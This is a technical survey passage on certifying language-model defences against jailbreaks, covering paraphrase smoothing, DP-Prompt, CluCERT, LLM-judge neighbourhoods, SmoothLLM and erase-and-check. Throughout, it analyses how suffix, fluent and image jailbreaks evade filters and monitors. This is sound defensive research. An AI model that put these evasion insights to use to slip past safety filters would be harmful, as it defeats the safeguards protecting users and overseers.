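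With voting, the rewriter could make some mistakes. Suppose it returns the canonical text with probability at least q for every paraphrase of x, and the base model answers A to that text. Then A gets at least a fraction q of the votes on every paraphrase, and any q above one half is enough for a certificate. But the bound has to hold for the worst paraphrase, and testing ordinary paraphrases shows only the average probability.

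Ji and colleagues' preprint contains some evidence of how a rewriter behaves under attack. They had Vicuna paraphrase 100 jailbreaks that GCG had produced by adding apparently meaningless suffixes to harmful requests. Vicuna dropped the suffix in 17 cases and turned it into a readable instruction, such as to answer in verse or in Korean, in the other 83. They then showed people a model's answer to one of the original jailbreaks and the paraphrases of two jailbreaks that made the same request with different suffixes. People picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paraphrases had therefore kept some information about how the suffix affected the model's answer.

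If adding an instruction to answer in verse changes the meaning of a request, the rewriter was right to keep the difference. But then the jailbreak lies outside the neighbourhood of the bare request, and even a perfect canonical rewriter would give no guarantee about it.

### DP-Prompt

One kind of paraphrase noise has a proven bound for all pairs of prompts. Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023) introduced it in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* to hide who wrote a text. Their method, DP-Prompt, paraphrases whole texts, as Mattern and colleagues had proposed, but it instructs an existing language model to do so instead of training one.

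At each step of the paraphrase, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score u_v, called a logit. DP-Prompt clips the logits, which means that it raises any below a minimum b₁ to b₁ and lowers any above a maximum b₂ to b₂. It then draws the next token with probability

P(v) = exp(u_v/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Let u be the logits for prompt x and u′ those for prompt x′, after the same first words of the paraphrase. The probability of drawing v for x, divided by the probability of drawing it for x′, is

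exp((u_v − u′_v)/T) · Σⱼ exp(u′ⱼ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T).

Clipped logits can differ by at most b₂ − b₁. The first factor is therefore at most exp((b₂ − b₁)/T), and so is the ratio of the two sums. For a paraphrase of n tokens, the bounds multiply, and the two probabilities of any paraphrase differ by a factor of at most exp(ε), with

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T.

The appendix to Utpala and colleagues' paper states the theorem without the factor of 2, but the proof and the main-text statement include it. *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box* (2024) and *DP-GTR* (2025) give the same bound for a single token.

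As with metric differential privacy for single words, this inequality yields a certificate. If p_A is 0.99, the error probability of 0.01 can grow by a factor of at most exp(ε), so it stays below one half as long as exp(ε) is less than 50, or ε is less than about 3.9. For a paraphrase of 30 tokens and a logit range of 10, ε is 600/T, so the temperature must be above about 153. At that temperature, the model's most likely token is at most 7% more likely than its least likely one, so the "paraphrase" is an almost random string of tokens.

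Utpala and colleagues used temperatures between 0.75 and 2.0. At 1.5, the same example gives an ε of 400, and exp(400) is far too large to guarantee anything. Yet paraphrases already lose meaning at these temperatures. At 2.0, ChatGPT's paraphrase of a complaint about a garage included "my oil change was nowhere caplow". With Flan-T5, a small open model, a classifier's score (out of 1) for recognising sentiment in paraphrased film reviews fell from 0.75 at temperature 0.75 to 0.40 at temperature 1.75.

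The size of ε matters less for DP-Prompt's original purpose of hiding authorship, because Utpala and colleagues measured privacy by trying to identify authors from the paraphrases. At a temperature of 1.5, ChatGPT's paraphrases of film reviews kept their sentiment fully recognisable and reduced the author-identification score by 46% for an attacker trained on the original reviews and by 26% for one trained on paraphrases. DP-Prompt can thus hide an author's style in practice, but at the temperatures where it does so, the formula gives no useful certificate.

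Sampling only from the most likely tokens is a common way to reduce nonsense at high temperatures. Restricting Flan-T5 to the top 40 tokens raised the sentiment score at a temperature of 1.75 from 0.40 to 0.67. But the restriction also removes the guarantee, because a token may be in the top 40 for one prompt and not for the other, which makes the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts infinite.

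Another obstacle, besides the temperature, is that the bound holds for all pairs of prompts, whatever they mean. If ε is below 3.9 and a single prompt has a p_A of 0.99, the smoothed model must give answer A to every prompt, including both "how to make a bomb" and "how to make a cake". With a larger ε, the formula certifies nothing at that p_A. No setting makes the formula cover paraphrases without also covering every other prompt.

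A more useful bound would be small for prompts that share a meaning and large for others. The derivation shows that if replacing x with a paraphrase moves no logit by more than δ, then ε is at most 2nδ/T. For 30 tokens at a temperature of 1, δ would have to stay below 0.065 for every paraphrase in the neighbourhood and at every step of every possible rewrite. Clipping could enforce this only by squeezing all logits into a range of 0.065, which would make the text random again.

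### CluCERT

*CluCERT* combines synonym replacement with a filter for meaning and claims a certificate for the result. It processes a prompt in four steps.

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. The noise selects a random share of these words and replaces each with a similar word, taken mainly from WordNet and from neighbours in an embedding space.
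3. BERT turns every noisy copy into a vector. A filter removes copies that are too dissimilar to the original, and a clustering algorithm groups copies by similarity and keeps the largest group.
4. A language model answers the remaining copies, and the majority answer wins.

The certificate starts from the masking bound, with Δ as the share of copies that show at least one changed word. *CluCERT* multiplies this shift by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which it calls semantic recovery stability. The idea is that the answer often survives even when a changed word is visible. The certificate holds if

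p_A − p_B > 2γΔ,

where p_B is again the runner-up's probability. Any γ below 1 makes this condition easier to satisfy than the masking bound.

The table shows *CluCERT*'s average certified radii, measured in words. The results use ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model, 1,000 noisy copies per text and a nominal confidence of 95%. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

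| Method | SST-2 | AG-News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| *CluCERT* without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

It also ran about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoised smoothing, largely because looking up synonyms does not require a language model. With Vicuna as the base model, TextBugger, an attack that misspells or replaces words, succeeded against it on 41.3% of the SST-2 texts, compared with 44.6% against self-denoised smoothing and 52.3% against RanMASK. The proof does not match the algorithm, which affects the radii but not these attack results.

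The first mismatch is in γ, which the proof defines as the largest probability that the noisy copies of two texts get different answers, taken over all pairs of texts within the claimed radius and all choices of visible words. The proof treats the rest of each copy as fixed once the visible words are chosen, so for a deterministic base model each of these probabilities is either 0 or 1. A single pair of copies with different answers therefore makes γ equal to 1, which reduces the result to the masking bound.

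In its calculations, *CluCERT* instead sets γ to roughly p_A. This assumes that the base model returns A about as often on copies showing a changed word as on copies in general. An attacker can choose words for which this assumption is false. Suppose each word of a review stays visible in 30% of the copies. The base model answers "positive" whenever it sees a particular adjective and in 65% of the other copies, so p_A is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, or 0.755. By *CluCERT*'s estimate, changing one word can lower this by at most 0.755 × 0.3, which leaves 0.53, so the answer is certified. But if the attacker replaces the adjective with a word that makes the base model answer "negative" whenever it is visible, only 45.5% of the copies remain positive and the answer changes. This error matters most when the vote is close, because the estimate is nearly the same as the valid bound when p_A is close to 1.

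The replacement step causes a bigger problem. The masking proof works because two texts produce identical copies whenever the noise hides all the changed words. But a blank has no synonyms, so *CluCERT* has to look up synonyms of the original word. If an attacker changes "wonderful" to "dreadful", copies that contained "marvellous" now contain "awful", so one changed word can affect every copy. For a review that depends on this word, p_A could be 1, and the formula would certify at least one change whenever Δ for a single word is below one half, even though the true radius would be zero. SAFER and self-denoised smoothing both avoid this error.

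The main theorem bounds the vote over all noisy copies, but the algorithm counts only those in the largest group, so the theorem does not cover this filter. Whether a copy counts depends on its similarity to the original prompt and on the other copies drawn with it, so the same text may count for one prompt and not for another. Even a fixed filter that keeps 40% of the copies can turn a shift of 0.1 among all copies into a shift of 0.25 among those it keeps. The confidence calculation also assumes independent votes, but grouping the copies makes the votes dependent.

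A second theorem, that clustering enlarges the certified radius, depends on the assumption that clustering raises the winner's probability and lowers the others'. Even then, a small rise may not enlarge the radius, because the radius is a whole number of words. A filter that examined each copy separately, without access to the original prompt, would be sound if the vote counted rejected copies against A, because the filter and the language model would then form one base model. But counting rejected copies against A would tend to lower p_A, whereas *CluCERT* uses its filter to raise it.

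The radius also applies to the shortened text from the first step, while an attacker changes the full prompt. Adding one word to the prompt could change the importance ranking and replace several words of the shortened text. The ranking model is in effect a limited canonical rewriter, and nobody has proved that it stays stable under attack.

Even a correct proof would be awkward for the mathematics problems, because the neighbourhood is defined by how many words change, regardless of their meaning. A valid radius of one word would guarantee that the smoothed model gives the same result when "five apples" becomes "six apples".

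## Letting a language model decide which prompts are near

A more direct way to find the prompts that mean the same as x is to ask a language model. Suppose a judge model reads two prompts and returns a score J(x, x′) from 0 to 1 for how close they are to being equivalent. The neighbourhood of x is then every prompt that scores at least a chosen threshold τ:

N(x) = {x′ : J(x, x′) ≥ τ}.

A language-model judge can use information that edit counts and embeddings miss. It can read the whole conversation, so it can distinguish a question about killing a frozen program from one with the same wording about a neighbour's dog. It can detect an added "not" and recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. Its instructions can also specify the task, for example by having it decide whether the two prompts should get the same answer, which is the same-answer demand itself.

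### Agreement with people

Recent models agree with people on most ordinary rewordings. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged 1,072 pairs of reworded questions on whether one could replace the other without changing the desired answer. They agreed with an automatic equivalence check on 96.9% to 98.0% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports agreement above 92% on each of four datasets. By contrast, *PARAPHRASUS* (2024) found an average error of 20.9% for its best prompt, and changing a verb to the passive sometimes caused errors.

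The high figures come from rewordings that the automatic check had already accepted. They measure how often it wrongly accepts a pair (about 28 of the 1,072), but not how many good rewordings it rejects. Most machine-written rewordings are also easy cases. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o found five failures among 2,400 rewordings, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with GPT-4o on all but those five.

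*PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) used a harder test. It had three open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters score sentence pairs from nine datasets, with pairs ranging from unrelated to equivalent, and compared the scores with human ratings. The average rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.83, where 1 means the models and people ranked the pairs in the same order. It was above 0.80 for texts of fewer than ten words but only 0.64 for those of 20 words or more, and many prompts are longer than that. Smaller models did worse, with a correlation of 0.73 for a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and 0.33 for one with 1 billion.

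Newer judges have a different problem with length. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) took passages of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and changed one sentence in each by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. Seven models then scored the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. All seven scored negation lowest, which many embedding models fail to do, and a single sentence compared with its negation averaged between 18 and 52. But in passages of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the negated pairs at 90 or more. GPT-4o, a much older model, did so for only 16%.

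GPT-5.6 Sol's scoring was not necessarily wrong, because the passages were nearly identical and the instructions called for higher scores when topics were shared. But a neighbourhood based on such scores would be useless for many prompts. If a page of instructions includes "send the payment", a neighbourhood with a threshold of 0.9 would probably include the same page with "do not send the payment" instead.

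Stricter instructions help only partly. When Aksoy and colleagues gave Gemma 4 a scale whose top level means "completely equivalent", its average score for negated passages fell from 81 to 64. It still put 75% of the "and"/"or" swaps in the top level, although deleting files that are old and unused is very different from deleting files that are old or unused.

Rewording the judge's instructions can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. The annotators in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) mostly agreed that several versions of an instruction described the same task, but the judge models' verdicts varied considerably between versions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the policy that safety judges apply. One judge changed between 7.6% and 26.6% of its verdicts, depending on how one counts replies with no readable verdict. A certificate would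 have to specify the exact model version, instructions, threshold and sampling settings, because changing any of these changes the neighbourhood.

### Testing one prompt and covering them all

Deciding whether a particular prompt belongs to N(x) takes one call to the judge. A certificate has to show something about all of them, namely that

min P(base model returns A on a noisy copy of x′) > ½,

where the minimum runs over every x′ in N(x).

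The length of the shift determines how low this probability can fall under Gaussian noise, and the number of edits determines it under deletion noise. A judge's score of 0.95 has no known relation to how much the noisy copies of the two prompts overlap. Relating them would require a proof that, for every pair of prompts with a score above τ, the total variation distance between the distributions of their noisy copies is below some limit. None of the certificates described so far contains such a proof for a judge model.

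Without a theorem, one would have to check each member of N(x). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, which is too many to run the judge on each. An automated search could look for accepted prompts that change the smoothed model's answer, but failing to find one would not prove that none exist.

Sampling gives a weaker result. Suppose a paraphrasing model writes rewordings of x, the judge discards those below the threshold, and the system correctly answers all 3,000 that remain. We can then say with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 0.1% of the accepted rewordings from this paraphrasing model. That is useful for estimating how often ordinary users will see failures, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. If the paraphrasing model picked evenly from a trillion accepted rewordings, a failure rate just under 0.1% would leave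 nearly a billion that work as attacks.

### Symmetry and chains

A judge can give a different verdict when the two texts swap places. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether 1,725 pairs of sentences were equivalent, then swapped the sentences and asked again. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.74 to 0.72, and GPT-4o mini's stayed at 0.67. F1 is computed over all the pairs, so many individual verdicts could have flipped in opposite directions with little effect on the score.

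Asymmetry matters because a deployed system receives the altered prompt x′ rather than the original x. A certificate computed for x′ covers N(x′), so it protects the original answer only if x belongs to N(x′). This condition can fail even when x′ belongs to N(x).

This is easy to repair by asking in both directions. *VISTA* (2026) counts two texts as equivalent only if the judge finds that each follows from the other. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) combines the two probabilities into one score,

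√(P(a ⇒ b) · P(b ⇒ a)),

where a ⇒ b means that b follows from a. This score is symmetric, but it can hide a one-sided relation. If the judge is certain in one direction and gives 0.64 in the other, the result is 0.8. Requiring both probabilities to exceed the threshold avoids this.

Even when asked twice, the judge may accept x and y as equivalent, and y and z, but reject x and z, so the relation need not be transitive. Most measurements of such violations concern which of two answers is better, so they are only indirect evidence about equivalence. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found violations in 0.8% to 4.1% of cases on average, depending on the judge, with many concentrated in a few documents. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that 85–90% of violations arise from ties, which are the closest thing in these experiments to a verdict of equivalence.

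One way to force transitivity is to link every accepted pair and treat all texts connected by a chain of links as one group. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) and *VISTA* do this for sets of generated answers, and it works tolerably well for a few dozen answers. If applied to all possible prompts, it would put both ends of every chain of small rewordings in the same neighbourhood, including the polite request for quiet and the apparent threat from the earlier example. A certificate does not need transitivity, so it is better to leave the neighbourhoods as they are.

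### What a wrong verdict does

If the judge wrongly accepts even one prompt that should get a different answer than x should, N(x) fails the same-answer demand. Then either N(x) cannot be certified, or the smoothed model is wrong about one of the two prompts. So even a judge that is right about 99.9% of pairs does not guarantee that N(x) meets the demand. Wrongly rejecting a rewording does less harm to the proof, but the certificate does not cover that rewording.

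Raising the threshold reduces wrong acceptances and increases wrong rejections. The stricter filter in *Same Question, Different Answers* has the same effect, because it keeps a paraphrase only if several judges all accept it. If two judges each accepted 3% of bad paraphrases and their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.09%. Models trained on similar text probably share some mistakes, so the actual rate would probably be higher.

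The high agreement rates on friendly paraphrases come from tests in which nobody was trying to fool the judge, so they are also a poor guide to text that someone has written to cause an error. A judge is a neural network, and smoothing exists because such networks can be misled. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), the safety filter Llama Guard 3 scored the reply "I cannot assist with that" at 0.96 and a reworded version at 0.72. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) tested two small filters on 1,097 known jailbreaks, and one missed 34% while the other missed 79%. These filters judge harm, not equivalence, and are weaker than the best current models.

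### The circularity objection

As with a distance fitted to the task, a judge that recognised every rewording of a harmful request would already be the filter we want. It could compare each prompt with a list of harmful requests, without noise, a vote or a certificate. If the judge is less reliable than that, the certificate covers the wrong set of prompts.

The same idea also gives a trivial certificate. A system could store its answer to x and return it whenever J(x, x′) ≥ τ. Every prompt in N(x) would then get the same answer by construction, even if the judge accepted every prompt, so the value of the guarantee depends entirely on the quality of the judge.

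One reasonable reply is that a judge used only to define the neighbourhood never has to run while a user is waiting. It can therefore be a much larger model than the deployed filter, spend several minutes on each pair, and pass doubtful cases to people. It can also stay private, so attackers can't query it repeatedly to learn where it fails, as they can with a deployed filter. Machine learning already uses this division of labour when people slowly label a test set for a fast classifier.

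*Guarding the Meaning* uses a judge in this way, but only to train safety filters before deployment, and it provides no certificate. A small language model checks whether paraphrases keep the meaning, and training on the accepted ones makes the filters score them similarly. For the reply quoted above, the trained filter's score changed only from 0.94 to 0.93.

The reply shows that the definition has a purpose, but it does not supply the missing proof. A slower judge makes it harder to examine a large neighbourhood, and people can check only a tiny sample of it. People's verdicts are also an imperfect reference. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that when 20 graduate students compared answers to 50 questions, their preferences were often inconsistent, especially on the harder questions. Keeping the judge private also prevents outsiders from checking which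 prompts a certificate covers, which they could do if distance were an edit count.

The deployed filter also has a theoretical limit. Ball and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models certain harmful prompts get past every external filter that runs much faster than the model. A slow judge used to evaluate a system could still estimate well how often ordinary rewordings change the system's answer.

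### Grouping free-form answers

Judge models also make voting possible in smoothing. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. If each wording counted as a separate class, nearly every noisy copy would vote for a different class.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for models that receive an image and a text prompt and reply in text. An attacker can alter the image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and leaves the text prompt unchanged. A judge model then turns each reply into a class, such as harmful or harmless, or a command for a robot. The method treats the vision-language model and the judge as one base model, so the usual radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) applies to changes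 in the image.

For open-ended questions, the judge sorts the answers into groups, and the largest group determines the final answer. The first answer starts a group. The judge compares each later answer with one representative of every existing group, then either adds it to one of those groups or starts a new one.

They tested the harmful/harmless version on LLaVA 1.6, with the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as the judge and σ = 0.5. The average radius was similar to those for image classifiers. Using 100 noisy images instead of 10,000 reduced it by about half, close to the 49% their formula predicts. Certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 noisy images and about 38 seconds with 1,000, on four graphics processors. At least one harmful request got no certificate because the model complied with it on most of the noisy images.

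### Correcting for the judge's errors

The judge sometimes puts an answer in the wrong class. Seferis and colleagues therefore distinguish the share q of answers that the judge assigns to the winning class from the share p that truly belongs there. They consider two classes and assume that the judge is wrong with the same probability ε (below one half) whichever class an answer belongs to. An answer then counts for the winner if it belongs there and the judge is right, or if it doesn't and the judge is wrong:

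q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

If q is 0.85 and ε is 0.1, p is 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94. By a second theorem, p is never below q when q is above one half, so one can safely ignore the errors and use q in place of p.

Correcting for errors raises the winning class's estimated share. Under the assumption, errors take more answers from the winning class than they add, so they pull q towards one half and the true share must lie further away. If ε is only an upper limit, the formula exaggerates this correction. With a limit of 0.1 and an actual error rate of 0.02, the true share is 0.86, not 0.94. With ε at 0.2, the formula gives 1.08, which is impossible for a probability and means that the assumption is inconsistent with the observed q.

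The assumption of equal error rates is a strong one. Let a be the probability that the judge counts a losing answer as a winning one, and b the probability of the opposite mistake. The general formula is

p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b).

The table shows what different assumptions imply when q is 0.85 and σ is 0.5.

| Judge's errors | True share p | Radius for the true class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.52 |
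| 10% of the answers in each class | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 10% of winning answers, no losing ones | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 10% of losing answers, no winning ones | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 10% of all answers, every error in the winner's favour | 0.75 | 0.34 |

If the judge errs only towards the winning class, p is below q, and the second theorem gives too high a safe value. The difference between 0.83 and 0.85 is small, but the same error rate can change the result of a close vote. If q is 0.52 and 10% of losing answers are again miscounted, p is only 0.47, so the judge's majority would be "harmless" although most of the answers were harmful.

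Some evidence suggests that judges tend to err by treating equivalent texts as different. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which judges grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, and the most common error was failing to recognise that wordy refusals meant the same thing. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) found that a small judge tended to reject less obvious rewordings that a larger one accepted. If such errors mostly split the winning group, q is too low and the certificate is merely conservative. A safety judge that overlooks disguised harm makes the opposite error, which is the one an attacker would try to cause.

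Accuracy also varies with the task. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), judges and experts scored 100 lists of five answers by how the answers grouped in meaning. Their scores matched exactly on only 66% of the lists but were within one point on 91%. An average error rate also doesn't limit the error rate on a particular prompt. If a model's harmful answers to one request all take a form that the judge misses, the judge will count them all as harmless.

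The certificate still holds for the judged class. If the judge labels 85% of the answers "harmless", the smoothed model's judged majority will remain "harmless" for every image within the radius of 0.52, whatever mistakes the judge makes. Only the further claim that most of the answers really are harmless requires an assumption about the judge's errors. If only the judge's overall error rate ε on noisy copies of the input is known, p is at least q − ε, regardless of the direction of the errors. This bound gives the last row of the table.

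Even for the judged class, grouping answers can violate the Clopper–Pearson bound's assumption that votes are independent. Suppose the judge accepts A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. If B comes first, all three answers end up in one group, but if A comes first, C starts another. Each vote therefore depends on earlier answers. The judge's standards may also drift if it is shown all the members of a group. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) reports, for the related task of matching records, that larger groups admit new members more easily.

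A fixed reference answer would solve this. One could pick the reference from a small first batch, then draw fresh noisy copies and have the judge compare each answer only with the reference. The votes would be independent, and the judge's verdicts would not need to be transitive. The certificate would guarantee that, for every image within the radius, the judge accepts most answers as equivalent to the reference.

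Grouping answers this way works with any noise, but it doesn't extend the neighbourhood. The certificate of Seferis and colleagues doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the text prompt. They leave text to future work because it has "no direct analogue to Gaussian noise". With deletion noise, a judge could group free-form answers in the same way, and the certificate would cover every prompt within a few word edits. But at a deletion rate of 90%, the base model would answer fragments of the prompt, and the most common answer might be a request for more information.

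## What present guarantees for prompts cover and leave out

Some guarantees for prompts do not require a distance. Some of these assume that the attack has a particular form, such as a suffix added to an ordinary request. Others bound the probability of a harmful answer to a random prompt from a stated distribution, so they do not cover every prompt. These guarantees apply to large language models, and most of the proofs are short. Whether real attacks fit the assumption or the distribution needs to be checked.

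### Suffixes that fail when characters change

SmoothLLM, the character-changing defence that many later papers use for comparison, has a guarantee for suffixes that stop working when enough of their characters change. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that replacing 10% of the characters in GCG's suffixes cut the attack's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. The defence therefore makes N copies of the prompt and replaces a share q of the characters in each with random ones. As in SemanticSmooth, a judge classifies the answers and the system returns one from the majority. A tie counts as harmless.

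The guarantee assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix differ from the original. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the noise picks M positions at random. The probability that i of these positions fall in the suffix is

h(i) = C(m_S, i)·C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

A random replacement sometimes equals the old character, so let b(i) be the probability that at least k of the i picked characters really change. The attack then fails on a single copy with probability

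α = h(k)·b(k) + h(k+1)·b(k+1) + …,

and the vote goes against the attacker with probability

Σ C(N, t)·αᵗ·(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Robey and colleagues call this the defence success probability. Their printed formula for α has C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) belongs, which appears to be a slip.

In experiments with Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Suppose the alphabet has 100 characters, the defence uses ten copies, and k is 8. If the noise replaces 10% of the characters, it picks 16 positions, on average about nine of them in the suffix. α is then 0.78, and the defence succeeds with a probability of 99%. If the noise replaces only 5%, it picks eight positions, and all eight must fall in the suffix. α is then 0.008, and the defence succeeds about once in a hundred million attempts.

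This probability is over the defence's random choices in a single attempt. Even at the better setting, someone who sends the same prompt 100 times has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

Nobody can check the assumption for a given suffix by trying every alternative, because there are 100⁹⁵ of them. Read literally, the assumption is also very unlikely to hold, because it requires every suffix of the same length that differs in k or more places to fail. If GCG finds two working suffixes of equal length that differ in eight places, neither is 8-unstable. An attacker might also search for suffixes that survive more changes. Robey and colleagues tried this with an approximation of their defence that GCG could optimise against, and the resulting attacks were no stronger than ordinary ones. This result is useful evidence, but the proof doesn't depend on it and can't replace it.

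They also propose a variant that loses less accuracy on harmless prompts. The variant answers the original prompt unless every noisy copy leads to a harmful answer, and the formula does not apply to it. As described, it would return the harmful answer whenever the suffix works on the original prompt but fails on at least one copy, so it is hard to see why its measured robustness was similar.

### Fitting the assumption to known attacks

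Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how quickly attacks fail as characters change. They used GCG and PAIR against the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate declined gradually and did not reach zero, which contradicts the strict assumption. They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. The probability that it fails on one copy is then at least

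α ≥ (1 − ε)·(h(k) + h(k+1) + …).

To choose k and ε, they fit a curve of the form a·e^(−bk) + c to the measured success rates. In their case study of GCG on Llama 2, the curve is

0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

An operator who accepts an ε of 0.05 needs a k of 6, because the curve falls below 0.05 at about 5.5 changed characters. With a prompt of 240 characters, a suffix of 100 and 24 replacements, α is at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for a defence success probability of 95%, but by their formula two would be enough, because the attack would have to succeed on both copies, which happens at most 0.5% of the time.

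That result may be too optimistic, because the measured success rate is an average over many attack prompts. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives the noise in 5% of copies, in which case voting removes nearly all the risk. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty survives in every copy and the others never do, in which case voting does nothing against the survivors. An attacker who tests suffixes in advance would keep those. The definition requires ε to hold for each suffix separately, which the fitted curve doesn't establish.

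The fitted curve also describes only the attacks it was fitted to. A new attack has its own curve, which nobody can measure before the attack exists. The threat model excludes attackers who adapt their suffix to the noisy copies, and according to the paper, its parameters may not carry over to other attacks and models. So the result is a forecast of how well SmoothLLM resists attacks like GCG and PAIR on these models. It is more realistic than the original guarantee for that purpose, but it gives no protection against future attacks.

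### Deleting the suffix

Erase-and-check, introduced by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, makes a weaker assumption about the suffix. It uses a safety filter that labels a text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the received prompt, then on the prompt with its last token deleted, its last two tokens deleted, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these texts, erase-and-check rejects the prompt.

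Suppose the filter flags a request P, and an attacker adds a suffix of 13 tokens. When the procedure deletes the last 13 tokens, P remains, so the filter flags it. The same argument works for every suffix of up to d tokens. With d at 20 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each request has about 10¹⁰⁰ such variants, and 21 runs of the filter are enough to check any one of them. The guarantee involves no noise, no p_A and no error probability from sampling. If the filter answers at random, the procedure rejects P with any such suffix at least as often as the filter flags P alone.

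The proof is exact for prompts as token sequences, but an attacker usually sends text. If the tokenizer merges the last letters of the request with the first letters of the suffix, deleting whole tokens cannot restore the request exactly. Deleting characters instead would avoid this problem but require more checks.

The guarantee is much stronger than those from smoothing because it only covers attempts to make harmful prompts look harmless. A single flagged text is enough to reject a prompt, whereas a majority vote has to protect both answers. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. This is true of a person typing into a chatbot, but someone who controls a web page that the model reads might well want it to refuse, and could add a harmful request to the page.

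Each extra check also gives the filter another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If it wrongly flagged 1% of texts, independently of each other, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The errors are far from independent, and in the experiments the procedure accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT, a small text classifier whose training included shortened harmless prompts. But some mistakes follow from the design. "Explain how to make a bomb disposal robot" becomes a request for a bomb when its last two words are removed. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the procedure must reject the original prompt too. These neighbouring prompts need different answers, which violates the same-answer requirement, and the procedure rejects both.

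If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try more deletions. The table gives the approximate number of filter runs for a received prompt of 100 tokens.

| Inserted tokens | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 1,800 |
| Two blocks of up to 20 each, anywhere | Over a million |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | 1.3 billion |
| Up to 20 scattered tokens | More than 10²⁰ |

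The number of shortened texts to check grows as (nd)ᵏ for k blocks and as nᵈ for scattered tokens, where n is the length of the prompt and d is the maximum number of tokens erased. On the short prompts in the experiments, checking with DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds for a block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered ones. Checking only a random 30% of the shortened texts caught more than 90% of GCG's suffix attacks, but this has no guarantee because the sample may miss the one text that equals the original request.

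Running the filter on harmful requests without any attack is enough to find the certified accuracy. Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 requests, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 in its test set. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of such defences, gives the DistilBERT figure as 99%. Both filters are now old, and a current one would presumably miss fewer.

The guarantee behind these percentages covers every suffix of up to d tokens, but only for the sampled requests. From 120 detections in 120 requests, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a detection rate of at least 97.5%, with 95% confidence, for requests from the same source. A reworded request that the filter fails to recognise gets past the procedure without any suffix.

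### When the attack has another form

A fluent jailbreak may have no separate suffix. In that case, no value of k makes SmoothLLM's assumption plausible, and if the attack survives more character changes than the noise makes, α is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. Erase-and-check has no added part to delete, so its guarantee covers only what the filter detects in the unmodified prompt. The paraphrasing defence of Ji and colleagues has no guarantee for any kind of attack.

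In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested six defences on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 publicly available jailbreaks. In their case studies, character noise increased the attacks' success rate, changing the number of tokens that erase-and-check deleted had no effect on it, and a whole-conversation monitor missed 87.9% of the successful attacks. For a given type of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence, so an average over the six models could hide large differences. The sample is small, and developers may already have trained their models to resist these public prompts. None of the prompts targeted a particular defence, so a determined attacker could do better. The results don't contradict the theorems, because these prompts don't meet the theorems' conditions.

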